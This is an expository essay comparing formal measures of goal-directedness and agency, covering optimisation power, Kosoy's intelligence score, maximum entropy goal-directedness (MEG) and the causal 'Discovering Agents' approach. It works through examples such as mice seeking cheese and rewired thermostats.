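Yudkowsky's optimisation power measures how unlikely it would be to do at least as well by chance. Given a preference ordering, one counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes $-\log_2$ of the result. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits of optimisation, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good.

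Choosing the preferences after seeing the outcome can inflate this figure. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses shows 30 bits of optimisation towards that exact sequence. Yudkowsky's message-length test corrects for this, because stating the preference also takes 30 bits. A reader of his post pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

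Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a score for policies that includes the price of the goal. Let $K$ stand for description length. Choose a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta_M$, which represents beliefs about the environment and gives more weight to environments that are simple to describe on a computer $M$. Then find the shortest policy $\pi'$ that expects to do at least as well as the policy $\pi$ under study, and subtract the bits needed to state $U$ and $M$. The score is the highest value that any choice of $U$ and $M$ can give:

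$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M,\pi'}[U]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M,\pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\Big)$$

A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some goal and some beliefs, every policy that does as well by that goal under those beliefs is at least $g$ bits longer than the goal and beliefs together. One variant Kosoy lists uses the probability that a randomly generated policy does as well, instead of the length of the shortest policy that does. This variant equals optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes, minus the number of bits needed to state the goal.

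Trivial goals fail this test. Stating the rule goal means stating the policy, so $K(U)$ is about $K(\pi)$. The shortest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ is no longer than $K(\pi)$, since $\pi$ itself qualifies, so subtracting $K(U)$ leaves about zero at most. Under a constant goal, every policy does equally well, including some that take only a few bits to write, so subtracting $K(U)$ again leaves about zero at most.

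Two different goals can still both score highly. Suppose a policy $\pi$ scores well with a utility function $U$ whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi$ never begins with some action $a$. Let $U'$ be the same as $U$ except that it is 0 for every history that begins with $a$. The policy does equally well under both. Because $U'$ is never higher than $U$, any policy that matches $\pi$ under $U'$ also matches it under $U$, so the change cannot add a shorter policy that does as well as $\pi$. Stating $U'$ takes only a few more bits than stating $U$, so the score falls by at most that many bits. Yet if a fault or an operator makes the program start with $a$, its later actions may still greatly affect its utility under $U$, but they cannot affect it under $U'$.

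Kosoy had conjectured that the utility function is close to unique for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected utility over all computable environments and whose score is infinite. If the same AIXI policy was optimal for two computable utility functions, then near any given history one should be a rescaling of the other. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader suggested altering the utility far away from anything the policy does. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and gave the example of an action the policy never takes. Another reader found two utility functions that are not rescalings of each other, even locally, and that both make "always choose the same action" optimal under suitable beliefs. That policy is too simple to score highly, so a weaker form of the conjecture might still be true. Kosoy thinks a rock has no canonical utility function,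 and she hopes for stable answers only when the score is very high.

The same problem arises in more ordinary cases, where goals differ only in detail. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks how one would distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it within a certain time. If a player has always won within that time, both goals fit. Description length favours the first goal, but only by the few bits needed to specify the time limit.

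### The optimiser is also a mechanism

Describing the maze robot by its goal seemed to save almost 20,000 bits, but only because the comparison was with a table of moves. A path-finding program with the target cell written into it is also an input-output rule, and it is at most as long as the goal and the optimiser together, so describing the robot by its goal saves nothing compared with the shortest description of the mechanism.

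Orseau and colleagues recognise the general form of this problem. If the devices include every computable rule, they include an interpreter, a program that accepts any goal and then acts as an agent with that goal would. Suppose the interpreter takes $c$ bits. Any agent can then be described as a device for $c$ bits more than its goal, so $M_d$ is at least about $2^{-c} M_g$, and

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) \le \frac{1}{1+2^{-c}}$$

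The evidence for agency never exceeds $c$ bits, however long the observer watches. The gridworld experiment avoided this bound because its devices could sense only one cell ahead and had no room for a planner.

A very capable program can be short. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's "telos" as roughly the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour optimises. The post handles constant goals well by also subtracting the bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same goal. But it assigns an enormous telos to an imaginary paperclip-making AI on the grounds that a system able to respond to any obstacle must have very complex behaviour. A few pages of code that search every possible continuation would play perfect chess, given unlimited time. That program responds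 to everything its opponent does, yet its behaviour has a very short description.

The interpreter bound does not apply to Kosoy's score, because the best policy for her priors is not computable and so no interpreter can produce it. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores. A reader objected that a short program could approximate the ideal agent very closely, and would then be a powerful optimiser with a low score. Kosoy accepts this. She regards the version with unlimited computation as a toy model and expects a realistic one to penalise computing time as well as length.

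A goal can regain its advantage if we count a program's running time as well as its length. In chess, an exhaustive search program is short but far too slow to run, while a trained network is fast but long. "It wants to win" can therefore be a much shorter description than any mechanism that is practical to run.

Orseau and colleagues consider a prior of this kind, the speed prior, which gives less weight to devices that take longer to compute. It creates the opposite difficulty. The agent description gets its planning free of charge, so if only devices pay for computation, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice, with a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. Nothing in the theory singles out a factor of two, and in close cases that choice decides the verdict. (Armstrong and Mindermann raise a further difficulty,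 that simplicity cannot separate a program's goal from its planner.)

### Which language?

The standard reassurance about the choice of programming language is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that

$$|K_1(s) - K_2(s)| < C$$

for every string $s$. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, this holds because either language can simulate the other, for instance through a compiler, and the compiler's length does not depend on $s$.

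The theorem does little to protect a test of agency from the choice of language. The test compares two lengths, each of which can shift by almost $C$, so a change of language can move the gap between them by nearly $2C$. The interpreter bound also limits the gap in the agent's favour to the length of a planner, which is close to zero in a language with a built-in planning command. If the test ignores the amount of computation and the planner is computable, no system, however sophisticated its behaviour, keeps an advantage as an agent in every language.

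There may be no natural choice of language for measuring description length. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine built to make a string of zeros more complex than any other string of the same length, which is the sort of machine a natural choice would exclude. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find such a choice by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to emulate. He imagined computers emulating one another at random and looked for a stable long-run share for each, but proved that no such distribution exists over all computers. He thinks the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants that depend on the choice of computer must fail too, although restricting the class of computers can help.

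Kosoy answers that changing the reference machine changes her score by only a bounded amount, so a high enough score stays high whichever reference machine is used. This does not help with small programs. A program with $n$ internal states takes at most on the order of $n \log n$ bits to write down, which also limits its score, and Kosoy leaves open whether any program comes close to that limit. A thermostat's score could easily depend more on the choice of reference machine than on everything else combined.

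In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) avoid having to choose a programming language by counting a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it rewards only a few transitions. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise as the optimum for a random sparse reward than to be drawn at random from all policies. To estimate this, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, solved half of them, assigned random policies in the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which policies rated as more goal-directed did less often. The measure is computable, but it still depends on a choice about what counts as simple. A heater that only ever keeps a cold larder cold would score badly on that feature because it stays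 in the same state, although it pursues its goal perfectly.

### Too little behaviour, or the right behaviour by luck

A goal can save only as many bits as it takes to describe the behaviour directly. The two-reading controller has one of four possible policies, so naming its policy takes 2 bits. Picking a goal from a list of four also takes 2 bits, so the goal saves nothing. A stone's behaviour contains even less information. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a stone in a maze with some cheese. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is no different from an optimal cheese-seeker's. Any sensible model gives the only available action a probability of 1, which makes $M_d$ and $M_g$ equal and leaves the probability of agency at its starting value of one half.

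The same paper replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows a mouse whichever way it goes, so every move is optimal. Description length handles this case because a goal that every action serves equally well does not help predict the mouse's moves, and so does not shorten their description.

The observer is less reliable when a mechanism happens to do the one right thing. For example, a clockwork toy that can only roll forward might start in a corridor of the gridworld with the magenta balloon ten cells ahead and the other balloons behind. The toy makes nine moves with an empty cell ahead and one with the balloon ahead. Under the device average, this run has a probability of $1/220 \times 1/4$, or 1 in 880. Under the agent average, it has a probability of about 1 in 44, from a quarter for the choice of balloon and an eleventh for ten correct moves out of ten. The observer therefore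 gives a probability of about 95 per cent to the toy being an agent. A longer record of the same run would not correct this mistake, but moving the balloon behind the toy would, which is why causal definitions of agency depend on how a system's behaviour would change if its actions had different effects.

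## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Comparing agents with devices requires a list of possible devices, and the result can depend on which devices are listed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the comparison instead. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts what a program does than random guessing would. MEG quantifies Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when doing so helps to predict behaviour.

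A goal on its own predicts only what a perfect agent would do, and a single mistake would refute that prediction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a range of predictions from each goal, one for every level of competence. For each attainable level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that attains it. Of these policies, they choose the one that best predicts the observed policy, then subtract the score of a uniform guess from its score.

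"Most random" means having the highest entropy. A policy's entropy is the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gave to each action it took, summed over its decisions. A less random policy would contain some regularity that the goal does not explain, such as a habit of turning left. Predicting the most random distribution also minimises the worst-case expected logarithmic loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the known facts (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

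Write $\Pi_U$ for the collection of most-random policies for a utility function $U$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the program's decisions $D$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the program observes before each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has.

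### A mouse and some cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with a block of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time has an expected utility of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

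For a single decision, the most random policy with a given expected utility is noisily rational. It moves towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \log 2$. The average log-probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. For a uniform guess, the average is $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so MEG is 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best prediction is the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, which gives every move probability 1. MEG is then $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$ nats.

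If the utilities were 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the best $\beta$ would be $\log 4$, but the predicted probabilities and the score would be the same. Multiplying a utility function by a non-zero number or adding a constant to it never changes MEG. A simpler method would fix $\beta$ at 1, as researchers often do when inferring rewards from behaviour. Under that method, doubling the original utilities would raise the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour would be the same.

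MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in the collection. It is at most the sum of $\log |\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, which is 0.69 for one choice between two directions. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy for the goal. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision can add evidence.

A goal that the program cannot affect always scores zero. If the utility depends only on tomorrow's weather, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that attains it gives every action equal probability, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance.

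Over a series of decisions, the most random policies still have the exponential form, but with a different value for each action. In place of the value of the best next action, the calculation uses a smoothed maximum,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

which approaches the ordinary maximum as $\beta$ grows. To find the best $\beta$, MacDermott and colleagues follow the slope of the score, which is

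$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$$

The search raises $\beta$ while the program's expected utility is higher than that of $\pi_\beta$, the policy that models it, and stops when the two are equal. At $\beta = 0$, the model assigns every action the same probability, and the score is zero for any program. The slope of the score with respect to $\beta$ depends on the program only through its expected utility, so the final score does too.

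Mice that behave quite differently can therefore have the same score. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the others were calculated with the same formula.

| What the mouse does | Expected utility | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always gets cheese on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time on the right | 0.6 | 0.19 |
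| Always moves left | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 |

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in capability. A mouse that tries its best but has a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and so might a mouse that has a keen sense of smell but often doesn't try. MEG gives both mice a score of 0.19.

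### Searching for an unknown goal

An auditor might suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in what way. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to check: one that is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way.

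"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each move there is a 30 per cent chance that wind carries it an extra square up. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. To search for an unknown goal, a small neural network is trained to represent a utility function over the squares.

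The first experiment replaced some of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. With 10 per cent of moves random, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal that the search found. At 50 per cent the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent 0.008 and 0.091. Both scores approach zero as the behaviour becomes random, as they should. But even when few moves were random, the search found a goal that scored about ten times as high as the reward the policy was mostly following. The cliff may explain this, because a few stray moves beside it lose so much of the actual reward that much more random policies can get just as much.

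The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by lengthening the goal region from one square to four.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, many policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing it. This explains why the score in the second column falls, although it rises slightly at four squares. The third column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward does. The search can also miss the best goal. With one goal square, it averaged 34.3, while the actual reward scored 37.8.

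In the four-square case, the highest-scoring goal found was not the goal that produced the policy. MacDermott and colleagues consider the higher score correct because a narrow target is harder to hit by accident. That is reasonable if the score measures whether the program is pursuing any goal at all. But an auditor who mistook the narrow goal for the program's real one would conclude that the further goal squares were not part of its goal, and could wrongly predict where it would go if the nearer ones were blocked.

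A theorem in the same paper also implies that a high score for an outcome does not show whether the program values it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. Any utility function over hunger can be converted into one over cheese by assigning to each cheese outcome the average utility of the hunger that follows it. The new function gives every policy the same expected utility as the old one, so the mouse must score at least as high for cheese as for hunger. This helps in looking for long-term goals, because a program that pursues an outcome next week only through its effects on tomorrow will also appear to pursue something tomorrow.

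### Goals that MEG cannot tell apart

The mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG for cheese as the mouse that always gets it. More generally, a program has the same MEG for a goal as for its exact opposite, because multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves MEG unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. However, someone who wants to know which goal a program is pursuing also needs to know the direction, which MEG doesn't show.

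They suggest a correction in a footnote, which is to multiply MEG by the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}[U]$$

so that any policy that does worse than random gets a negative score. The cheese-avoiding mouse would then score −0.69 for getting the cheese and +0.69 for avoiding it. (The measure that Everitt and colleagues propose is also negative for performance worse than random.) The correction separates a goal from its opposite but leaves every other tie in place.

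The two-reading heating controller produces such a tie. Over ten steps starting from a cold reading, it gives five warm readings. Tossing a coin at each step would also give five on average, so MEG for the warmth goal is zero. The change goal scores the maximum of $10 \log 2$, about 6.9 nats, because the controller's policy is the only one that changes the reading at every step. The rule goal gets the same score. As long as the heater works, following the rule always changes the reading, so the two goals give identical rewards on every possible run. MEG therefore rules out the everyday description of this controller as trying to keep the room warm, but it does not distinguish between the change goal and the rule goal.

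The score also depends on the choice of target variables. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, which is the trivial rule goal again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. They avoid this problem by leaving the program's actions out of the target variables.

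This helps only if the actions can't be inferred from the remaining variables. They can be inferred from the controller's readings, because each reading shows whether the heater was just on. Adding the cheese's position to the targets can have the same effect. A mouse that always moves left scores zero if the only target is whether it gets the cheese. If the cheese's position is also a target, the class includes a utility function that favours getting cheese on the left and missing it on the right. Always moving left is the only optimal policy for that function, so the score rises to 0.69. Every other deterministic mouse would also score 0.69 for some function in the class. Excluding everything the program observes can also mislead. MacDermott and colleagues note that a program that pursues whatever goal its instructions give it will seem less goal-directed than it is unless the targets include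 those instructions.

Short records can also make random behaviour look purposeful. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating MEG by averaging over recorded runs, and call this estimate unbiased and consistent. It is consistent, because the error disappears as the record grows, but it is biased upwards, because the best prediction is chosen after seeing the record. If a mouse chooses its move by tossing a coin, its true score is zero. After a single run, however, the estimate is always 0.69, because some policy in the collection predicts with certainty whichever move the mouse made. After two runs it still averages about 0.35. Searching over many utility functions gives more ways to fit chance patterns in a short record.

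### Can a measure of goals be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be called objective, and use MEG as their main example of a behavioural measure. Some of their objections concern cases where behaviour gives no information about an agent's goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, they argue, every strategy is optimal, so wandering at random cannot be distinguished from looking for cheese. They conclude that under MEG's definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

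However, the definition makes MEG for cheese zero in an empty grid. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese. They are equal only in that the goal predicts none of them better than chance. The example does show that we cannot tell from a score of zero whether the mouse would want cheese if there were any. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and describe MEG as measuring the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

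The same arithmetic gives zero MEG for both the stone that cannot move and the mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. The stone has one option at each step, so its maximum score is $\log 1 = 0$. For the mouse, Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the answer depends on how one draws the model, because its moves lead to different states with the same utility. The theorem about goals outside a program's influence might not apply to every version of the model. But all policies still have the same utility, so the most random one is the uniform policy and MEG is zero.

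Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that goes for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or only the protein in it. Suppose a mouse has four directions to choose from, with cheddar in one, brie in another and nothing in the other two, and it always goes to the cheddar. The goal of getting cheddar scores $\log 4$, or 1.39. The goal of getting any cheese predicts an even split between two directions, so it scores $\log 4 - \log 2$, or 0.69. MEG gives the more specific goal a higher score here, whereas description length penalises every extra detail. If the brie were not there, the two goals would give identical rewards and tie at 1.39. MEG can distinguish a coarse goal from a fine one only in an environment where pursuing them leads to different results, and even then the mouse may have gone to the cheddar out of habit.

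Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that causal models of a single agent fail when agents respond to one another. In their example, two mice move simultaneously, and each one's decision depends on the other's. This creates a cycle in the causal graph, which MEG's definition does not allow. But simultaneous moves cannot be responses to each other. If each mouse instead responds to the other's previous move, the arrows run forwards in time and there is no cycle. The remaining circularity is strategic, because the best rule for each mouse depends on the rule the other follows.

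An observer can still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's policy as part of the environment. This works even when the mouse bluffs, which is one of the complications Rajcic and Søgaard raise. If a mouse gets more cheese by first moving away from it to mislead its rival, its expected utility rises and so does its score. But the score applies only against a rival with that policy. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that working out both mice's best strategies together quickly becomes intractable, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be intractable in large environments even for one agent.

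They think looking inside the program would not help, because many different internal arrangements can produce behaviour directed at the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then tried to train another classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the goal leaves no trace in the network, because multiplying a linear network's layers together gives the boundary it has learned between the two classes, which should usually reveal the task.

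Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about objectivity through a different, philosophical argument. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which includes where one draws the system's boundary, which causal variables one considers, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They mention maximum entropy as one principle researchers use to decide which goals are meaningful. They leave a formal proof to future work.

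MEG is not objective if "objective" means independent of any such choices, and its definition makes this clear. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts it as a strength that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. But once observers have agreed on the environment, the targets and the class of utility functions, they should all get the same score. An observer who wants to see the two-reading controller as seeking warmth still cannot get its score for that goal above zero over those ten steps. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

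The environment is the hardest of these choices to defend, because the program may end up in a different one. MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move leads them to spend their time in different places. A goal may also predict behaviour well in one environment only because it coincides there with the program's real goal. They suggest that changing the environment and observing how the program's behaviour changes might distinguish the two goals.

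## Whether the program would adapt, and where its boundary lies

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is also optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

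The rock is a problem for any test that considers only what a system actually does, and so is the clockwork toy that happens to roll into a balloon. The observer described by Orseau and colleagues would mistake the toy for an agent. Under the new definition, the toy is not an agent, because it would still roll forward if the balloon were behind it. Kenton and colleagues see a second advantage in small settings. When a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is already too short for a goal to compress, but the system can still change its choice when the consequences change.

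### Variables and their mechanisms

The formal definition uses structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable's value from the variables that directly affect it and random noise. An arrow runs from each variable to those whose equations depend on it. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. A barometer needle pointing to "rain" is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle there doesn't make it rain.

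In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

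$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and by choosing left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. But so should a mouse that likes the right-hand square, and a mouse with a fixed habit of going right would do the same.

To tell these mice apart, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary, or *object-level*, variable. The mechanism variable, marked with a tilde, sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. Separating the two kinds of variable also helps when something depends on an agent's disposition and not on what it does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides how much money to put in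 a box based on what it expects a player to choose.

If the mouse runs the same course repeatedly, an experimenter can intervene in two ways. An object-level intervention changes a single run after the mouse has settled on a policy, for instance by lifting the mouse onto the left-hand square, so it has no chance to adapt. A mechanism intervention changes every run, so the mouse can learn about the change, and the experimenter records its policy once it has finished learning.

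Let $p$ be the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose to go, and $q$ the probability that the cheese is on the right. Choosing right instead of left raises the chance of getting cheese by

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

which is 0.4 in the original setting. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the figure becomes −0.4, and the mouse should switch to the left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that $p = 0.25$. If both changes happen together, going right is best again.

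### How the algorithms find a decision and a goal

The first algorithm looks for causal arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. For the mouse, this produces the arrows $D \to X \to U$ and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also produces $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, because the policy responds to the ice and to the cheese's location. These last two arrows run against the order of events, from the consequences of the choice back to the policy behind it.

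The algorithm then picks out the arrows that it calls *terminal*. An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting any other variable. This shows that $W$ matters for its own sake.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting any other variable. This shows that $V$ was responding because of its own effects.

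The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If a lottery hands out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. The arrow from the cheese meets the first condition because $U$ doesn't affect anything else in the model. It also meets the second, because if the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to care where the cheese is.

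A second algorithm applies the following rule. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and its position is only a means of getting cheese. (A third algorithm works backwards from a diagram of decisions and utilities to the mechanism arrows it implies.)

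The experiments can thus separate goals that fit the original behaviour equally well. A mouse that likes the right-hand square ignores the cheese's location and still responds to the ice even when a lottery hands out the cheese, so the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the utility. A mouse with a fixed habit responds to neither the cheese's location nor the ice, so the algorithm finds no agent. The algorithm produces a different diagram for each of the three mice, although they all go right in the original setting.

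However, a mouse that wants to *avoid* cheese gets the same diagram as one that wants it, because both change their policy when the cheese moves. The experimenter can see which way each mouse switches, but the arrows show only that it switches. The diagram therefore identifies the variables a goal is about, but not how much the program values each of their possible outcomes.

### What the experiments assume

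Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. They assume that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention, that agents break ties in a fixed order, and that the experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic function. They also assume that each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents, and that only decisions have terminal arrows entering their mechanisms. This last assumption contains much of the definition of an agent, because it stipulates that only an agent's decisions adapt in this way. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms detect a certain kind of adaptation, but not that this adaptation is what makes something an agent.

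When the assumption about separate groups fails, the second algorithm miscounts the agents. For example, if a human and a robot pursue exactly the same utility, it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

A failure to adapt also has more than one possible explanation. A mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved may have a fixed habit, but it may instead have never learned of the move, or have learned of it and been unable to work out what to do. Who knows about a change matters even more when there are several agents. Earlier causal models of games assumed that either all agents or none knew about an intervention before choosing their policies, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that only some agents know about. But a researcher testing an unfamiliar program may not know which changes the program has detected.

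MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that it does not define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the modeller has to label the mechanisms by hand. If the modeller describes the same mouse without mechanism variables, the algorithm finds no agent, even though the causal structure is essentially the same. MEG does not depend on these labels. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer and that the algorithm is hard to run in practice. As written, the first algorithm may have to test each pair of variables under every combination of values for the rest, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are cheap, as in software simulations.

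Repetition partly answers the objection about labels. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The machines' odds affect the reward in the first round, and that reward affects the program's policy in the second. If we leave out the first round's choice and reward, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the policy. The mechanisms are then whatever stays fixed within each round. Repetition helps less with a person who changes strategy halfway through a round because of one surprise, because the policy then changes within the round.

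MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation comes in degrees. One can measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur.

### Rewired thermostats and frozen policies

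Now suppose someone rewires the heater of the two-reading controller so that *heat* cools the room and *off* lets it warm up. The controller still chooses *heat* when the reading is cold, which now keeps the room cold, and *off* when the reading is warm, which keeps it warm. Its readings used to alternate and now never change. The change goal and the rule goal used to give identical rewards and now give different ones. The rewiring does not change the controller's policy, so the controller is not an agent under this definition.

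Kenton and colleagues also conclude that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt. They add that its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combined system counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for what it does, in the same way. Once training ends and the developer freezes the policy, it generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects. But training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent, though generally not the policy it produces. They consider this important because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process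 that created them.

A program's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a user can teach a language model some things in the prompt. If a user tells a model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other one without any change to its parameters. Whether its policy has changed depends on the meaning of "policy". The rule that maps its whole history to an action is the same, but its response to the same request is different because the history now includes the user's message.

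Where we should draw the boundary depends on what we want to predict. A householder who wants to know what an installed thermostat will do after the rewiring should leave the factory out, while a buyer who wants to know what the manufacturer would sell for use with cooling units should include it. Likewise, knowing that a training process adapts to its environment helps us predict what retraining would probably produce, but it doesn't show that a policy already in use will pursue the same goal after a distribution shift.

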